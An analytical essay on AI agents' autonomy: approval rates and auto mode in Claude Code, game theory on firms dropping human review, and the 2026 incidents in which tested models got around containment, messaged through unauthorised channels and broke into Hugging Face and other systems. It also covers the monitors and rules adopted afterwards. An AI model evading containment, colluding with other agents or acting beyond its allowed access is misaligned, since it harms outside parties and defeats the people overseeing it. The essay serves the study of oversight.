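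People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

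The researchers' explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching the work as a whole. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Watching also gives less control than approval when an action is irreversible, because the user may interrupt only after the command has run.

The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before then. The increase from 20% to 40% may overstate how much a typical user changes, but it is still good evidence that some heavy users stopped approving individual actions within their first five months.

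Claude Code was also working alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and product improvements mattered as well as the models' abilities. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

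Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. It compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose. METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and developers have good reason to supervise an agent that fails half the time.

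The sample of tool calls covers many more kinds of work, though about half the calls were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so at least a quarter of the calls had nobody involved. The share that a person approved individually could be far below 73%, because "involved in some way" is a much looser standard than approving the action. However, some of the companies may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

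The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily. The published figures don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a person involved, which matters more for safety than the 73% figure for all calls. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps.

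### Did approving mean reviewing?

Anthropic has now published figures on how often people said no to the old approval requests and whether they caught the dangerous cases. Whether the approvals gave users any real control depends on both.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

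A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous. But the difference suggests that people pay much more attention when they have a real choice to make than when they have to approve one small step after another.

By June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had at some point skipped the permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

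Developers could do most of this without asking anyone, unless an administrator had blocked it. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from permission prompts was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. When the company formally delegated authority to the agent, it gave the agent less freedom than some engineers had already been giving it.

To find out whether people caught dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. They also gave the same commands to the automatic check. Its results and the testers' combine as follows:

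| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check was equally good throughout.

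A test like Anthropic's could show whether control-room operators check the advice of an assistant such as Enline's. Anthropic's result comes from over a thousand people and a deliberate trap, whereas the Vermont operator's mistake in Sandia's simulator was a single accident.

It still has serious limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about, and developers may look more carefully at commands that affect their own company. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was obvious, so the result is weak evidence about subtle mistakes. The published comparison also counts only the dangers that got through, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Only about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, which is somewhat reassuring.

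The check has also done worse on real mistakes. In March an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The August test suggests that such people may be rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

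In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that an automatic check works better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more confirmation from people outside Anthropic.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

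We can't tell from these percentages which mode is safer overall unless we know how often each one gets flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones would then contain serious harm, even though the percentage is much lower for auto mode. People also choose their mode, and they may choose to approve commands by hand when the work is risky.

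### When is a person's approval still worth having?

By a rough estimate from the test, requiring both a person and the automatic check to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, six more than the check alone.

If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person asked to approve every command would stop one extra dangerous command in about 175,000 prompts. At ten seconds a prompt, that is nearly 500 hours of work. At $100 an hour for a developer's time, the approvals are worthwhile only if that command would have done more than about $50,000 of damage.

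Under the earlier delegation rule, Δp is tiny here, so approval makes sense only where C is very large. C might be large enough when an agent could delete a company's customer records, but it is far too small when the agent could only damage a test file. The assumptions about prices and how often danger arises are only illustrative, and people would probably review better if they saw few prompts and each one mattered. That is a reason to keep human approval for a small number of serious actions and drop it for the rest.

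Anthropic similarly still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A case from inside the company shows why some protection is necessary. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of chips. The automatic check blocked the commands.

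### Fast, but in stages

The speed of delegation in software counts against the idea that institutions are slow to delegate in every field. Individual developers stopped approving agents' actions before their employers had a policy, and the supplier then changed the default for everyone who hadn't chosen one. No electric utility has delegated in this way. Vendors such as Oracle offer utilities restoration software with an automatic mode, but an update would be very unlikely to switch that mode on across the industry.

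Yet the official rollout was much like a cautious utility's. Anthropic began with a preview, tested the mode on its own staff, extended it to customers group by group and kept a way to return to manual approval. Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. After improvements, the check missed 7% of Apollo's test cases, down from 12%. Apollo had designed those cases to be hard, so the rate in ordinary work should differ.

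The same steps that might take a utility years took months in software, partly because evidence accumulates much faster. An agent that takes 200 actions a day reaches 3,000 in 15 days, while the five American utilities with restoration software would need about 11 years to reach 3,000 operations. A software company can also change every customer's copy within days, without sending out crews.

The benefits were large and went to the people who made the decision. At 200 prompts a day and ten seconds each, approvals would take a developer over half an hour, and the agent would sit idle whenever the developer was away. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But keen and productive developers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, so this doesn't prove that it made them faster.

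Pull requests also let developers delegate actions to agents without delegating the final decision. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents work overnight and has its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Adobe does the same with agents that build pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The agents take hundreds of steps without approval, but a person can still reject the result before customers see it. By contrast, when an operator lets software reconnect a feeder, the software's last step sends power to homes.

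Most of what developers have delegated is therefore work that people can inspect or undo. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to be slow to delegate consequential tasks, so the adoption of coding agents is much stronger evidence against the claim that delegation is slow in general than against their forecast. It would be stronger evidence against their forecast if companies also stopped reviewing changes to live systems where a mistake could endanger people.

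### Agents outside software

Agents could be making more decisions outside software than their share of tool calls there suggests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* correctly reports that no other field came close to software's share in Anthropic's February study. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. But a coding agent makes many calls to finish one job. If a coding task took 100 calls and a refund took five, 500 calls in each field would mean five coding tasks and 100 refunds.

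Some of those agents already act with little supervision. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7, and those that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2, and those that moved reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9. These examples fit the pattern in other industries, where people kept more control when a mistake could cause physical harm. They are weak evidence for it, though, because they come from the extremes of the data and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones.

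The risk scores also apply to one action at a time. Cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2 for risk, which may be fair for a single small trade, but an agent that quickly repeats a small mistake can do far more harm than its average score would lead people to expect. Knight Capital was ruined by millions of orders that would each have looked minor.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that other fields may take longer than software to trust agents. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. Even so, the October announcement extends auto mode beyond programmers, to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it has published figures only for Claude Code.

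## Will competition remove the gatekeepers, or will new ones appear?

Both are happening. Competition gives companies a reason to drop human approval wherever a mistake would mostly hurt someone else. Most of the new gatekeepers can only delay a company or raise its costs. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted what agents in its own research could do. The political response so far is mainly voluntary commitments, an undecided lawsuit and bills that Congress has not passed.

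### Why rivals might drop approval

Checking an agent's work takes time and money. A company that stops checking can charge less or deliver sooner, so it wins customers from rivals that still check. Those rivals must then stop checking too, or shrink. This can happen even if nobody wants less human control and every company would prefer that all of them kept checking.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave the argument its best-known form, which they called "gradual disempowerment". *Position*, the conference version of their paper, argues that people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover, because machines would become more competitive than people in work, decision-making, art and companionship.

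The idea is older than today's agents. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several companies race to build powerful AI and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, cutting safety improves a company's chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares the process to evolution because companies and armed forces keep whichever agents do best against rivals, which makes agents that take over human roles more common.

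*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes a legal version of the argument, calling the erosion of oversight in companies "just a matter of time". Directors may rely on subordinates, human or algorithmic, as long as they have good reason to trust them. But the paper also says human oversight will remain essential wherever people are still at least competitive at monitoring. It therefore predicts, without giving a date, that approval will disappear as machines improve.

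*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Anyone defending them also has to explain why competition has had such uneven effects so far. Self-driving car companies, for instance, competed hard but were slow to remove their safety drivers, and a simple game suggests why.

### A game between two firms

Suppose that firms A and B both use AI agents to manage payments for large clients.

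- The market is worth $100 million a year to the two firms together, before they pay for reviews or accidents.
- Having people approve the agents' actions costs a firm $10 million a year and prevents every serious accident.
- The firms split the market equally if they make the same choice. If only one drops approval, its faster service wins $70 million of business and leaves its rival $30 million.
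- A firm without approval has a 4% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, or $40 million a year on average. The firm itself loses only $300 million in such an accident, or $12 million a year on average. Clients and bystanders bear the rest.

The firms' yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 58 |
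| A drops approval | A 58, B 20 | A 38, B 38 |

A earns more by dropping approval whether B keeps it ($58 million against $40 million) or drops it ($38 million against $20 million). B faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn $38 million each, less than if both had kept it. Outsiders bear another $56 million a year in expected harm.

Now suppose that the law makes each firm pay for all the harm it causes:

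| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 30 |
| A drops approval | A 30, B 20 | A 10, B 10 |

Keeping approval is now the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm does better by keeping approval once its own expected loss exceeds $30 million a year, which here means bearing more than 75% of the harm. The $30 million consists of $10 million saved on reviews and $20 million in business taken from the rival. An electric utility has no rival to take business from, so in this game it would keep approval once its expected loss exceeded $10 million.

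Full liability isn't always enough. If an accident did $500 million of harm, the expected harm would be $20 million a year. Both firms would still drop approval even if they had to pay for all the harm, although each would save $10 million by causing $20 million of expected harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the same motives (impatience, harm to others, and the contest with rivals) in a model of AI development. Liability addresses the harm to others but leaves the contest in place. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms can race even when they expect to lose money, and they stop only if liability reaches twice the model's ruin parameter.

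Bankruptcy also weakens liability. A firm with $500 million can lose no more than that. Its expected loss from the $1 billion accident is therefore at most $20 million a year, so it drops approval anyway. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes they could never pay for. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge for the whole risk in advance.

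The game, however, overstates how well human approval works. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval prevented that share of the harm in the game, it would save about $5.4 million a year and cost $10 million. Society would then be better off if competition removed it, and the important question would be whether the firms replaced it with a better safeguard.

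Real companies also compete repeatedly, and the penalty for unsafe work may come late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which safe work moves a company forward by 1 step a round and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always chose unsafe work would typically advance 13.5 steps while a careful rival advanced 9. But each unsafe round raises the company's risk of losing all its winnings at the end, and until then it would appear to be doing better than its rival.

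Firms that expect to share a disaster may restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can pause or race at any moment, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their AI is only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but race if it is far more capable. Voluntary restraint therefore fails when the danger is greatest. Secrecy makes restraint even harder, according to the summary of related work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

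### Safety races that ended

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety are extremely common, and list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation as examples. Companies in these industries could push the cost of accidents onto workers, passengers or customers, who had trouble judging the danger. The races ended after regulation made companies bear those costs through inspections, liability or labelling.

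The drug industry is evidence for their case. Drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they generally do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize companies for failures. In the two-firm game, these penalties correspond to raising a firm's own loss above $30 million.

The list shows that regulation can end a race, but the delay varied widely. Steamboat boilers were killing Americans by 1816. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and did not set up effective inspections and licensing until 1852. New York moved faster, passing dozens of labour laws within three years of the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, which killed 146 garment workers. American utilities faced enforceable reliability standards nearly four years after the 2003 blackout. Coding agents went from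 manual approval to automatic checks by default in about six months, so even New York's pace could be too slow for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation is slow and that very rapid adoption would make regulating harder.

They also expect markets to do much to discourage poorly controlled AI, since it makes too many errors to be good business. Their evidence is that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving companies, pulled ahead while Cruise and Uber failed. Four companies are a small sample, and customers and regulators can notice crashes more easily than most AI errors.

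Competition between countries worries them less. They compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, which mostly hurt the country that allowed the stations and so gave governments no reason to race. That comparison fits an agent that mismanages its owner's accounts much better than one that breaks into another company's computers.

### Are AI agents more like cars or social media feeds?

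According to Narayanan and Kapoor, transport became safer than social media largely because people can trace the harm it causes. After a crash, it is usually clear whose vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. Meanwhile, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations.

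AI agents can resemble either. An agent's break-in at another company is like a crash, because it has an obvious victim who will look for the culprit. An agent that wrongly refuses one insurance claim in every 200 is more like a feed. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, 500 people lose money, but each sees only one refusal and can't tell whether it was part of a pattern.

Even an obvious mistake may be hard to attribute to one company. A retailer's AI agent might use one company's model, another's software and a third's database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided how to divide liability among such companies. At present, the employee who approved the last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

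This could preserve human approval for a bad reason. A legal analysis of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, discussed in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that job could realistically prevent. A company might then keep an employee to approve everything because blaming the employee costs less than fixing the software. The same study recommends asking for confirmation before high-impact actions, while the agent carries on with any work that does not depend on the answer. That would save much of the time lost to approval.

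Good records would make more agents like cars, because an investigator could trace a wrong refusal much as an engineer examines a wreck.

### Administrators, insurers and other private gatekeepers

Company administrators, like regulators, can delay the use of an AI agent, and they have done so briefly. Anthropic gave administrators at large companies about six extra weeks to review auto mode before making it the default for those companies.

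Insurers have begun to withdraw cover for generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims arising from it in general liability policies. A company with that exclusion bears more of the cost of its agents' mistakes, which moves it closer to the point in the game where keeping approval is the better choice. But the exclusion is only evidence that insurers are worried. It would count as a gate only if it made a company keep an approval step it would otherwise have dropped.

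*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a larger role for insurance, though this is a theory about a market that has barely formed. If liability becomes expensive, it argues, companies that sell agents will compete on their capacity to cover losses when an agent fails instead of on how much they can automate. An insurer could then offer a lower premium to a client that keeps the authority to approve large payments, as insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

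Courts have made companies pay for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong advice about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A sum that small gives an airline little reason to have staff check every answer.

A court has also restricted an agent directly. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary order against Perplexity, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. The customers had given the agent permission, but Amazon had not. An agent that acts on other companies' websites may therefore face a gatekeeper that neither its owner nor its developer controls.

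Auditors have had less effect so far. After the July break-in, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Auditors become gatekeepers only when a company must wait for their verdict before going ahead. The wait could be long, because METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

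Customers can punish careless companies if they find out about the carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which companies share the market in proportion to their speed, but a company that skips precautions may be exposed and lose its customers. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, it would get 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions, the company gains by skipping them unless the chance of exposure is at least one in six, since 60% × 5/6 = 50%.

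Customers have pushed both toward and away from manual approval. Claude Code still starts with manual approval under Anthropic's health-privacy configuration, while some of Gusto's engineers had been bypassing the approval prompts.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The summer of 2026 was a natural test of whether failures lead to new gatekeepers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and it intended them to have no internet access. The models got around the controls, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

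*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no employee told the agents to do this and that OpenAI took several days to notice. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

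OpenAI had already let these agents act without approval inside the test. The limit on what they could reach failed, and the ladder of authority does not measure that limit. An institution can keep the same approval rule and still lose control if an agent gets access to more than its owner intended.

OpenAI also had a warning. It concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and getting disallowed internet access. The people who could have stopped the tests did not recognise how serious this was. OpenAI had also not applied all the safeguards from its customer products to these internal tests.

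Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its models, too, were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. They broke into real outside systems, and in one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

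The problem also appeared outside the companies' own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). All these models had been told to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would misbehave, but much better evidence that a company can misjudge what its agents can reach.

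### Did any company reduce its agents' authority?

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company soon allowed a more limited form of code execution, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

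It also paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In August it found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model even before release, so it stopped much of its work with Astra until it could meet that requirement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described how the company would resume frontier training.

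The new safeguards are mostly automatic. Software monitors the models' internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour. The company wants software to eventually shut down severe cases by itself.

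Utilities after the 1965 blackout and stock markets after the Flash Crash also added automatic safeguards instead of going back to human approval.

By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But the restrictions fell mainly on its research, and Fortune (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued.

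Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same day, auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams. The two decisions concerned different risks, and auto mode has its own automatic check. Still, Anthropic gave customers' agents more authority by default despite the summer's break-ins.

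Competition could still weaken OpenAI's restrictions. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a rival that skipped it could run six agents with the computing power OpenAI needs for five. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards work before crossing agreed thresholds, and it argues that a company that restrains itself alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a company would prove its safeguards work.

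### Binding limits and promises

An agreement among AI companies to hold back could be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. A court could therefore stop the companies from holding back together. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing in research, but that distinction is harder to maintain when the safety measure is a delay.

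California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins a large enough judgment, weak containment could become too expensive for any developer. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI has not yet had to change anything because of it.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start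 work before they have standards to check against.

Even so, the accord goes further than Washington had gone before. Earlier in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency or auditing, even though people on both sides of the AI debate supported it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress. All would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. In the game, that change made both firms keep approval. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the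 middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it now.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it | What it means for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety policy | In use; OpenAI is rewriting it | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards during development of the most dangerous models |
| White House accord | First deadline on 31 December | Nobody; it is voluntary | Outside audits and internal controls |
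| California's frontier AI law | In force | The state, through fines | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | EU and national regulators | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| California's lawsuit | Undecided | A court, if the state wins | Possible penalties for weak containment |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | A new federal regulator | Power to block models; liability under one draft |

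OpenAI's policy has real effects, as the work it stopped on Astra shows, but the company can change the policy. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject the safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

The laws already in force also have gaps. California's law requires disclosure but does not require anyone to approve an agent's actions. European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the break-in, because it was for internal use only (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

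Rules for a few leading developers also have limited reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's monitoring. Perrigo reports that such models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones. In July, many of the largest technology companies urged the US government not to ban them. A business that runs its own copy would still answer to its administrators, insurer and customers, and to the courts if the agent caused harm.
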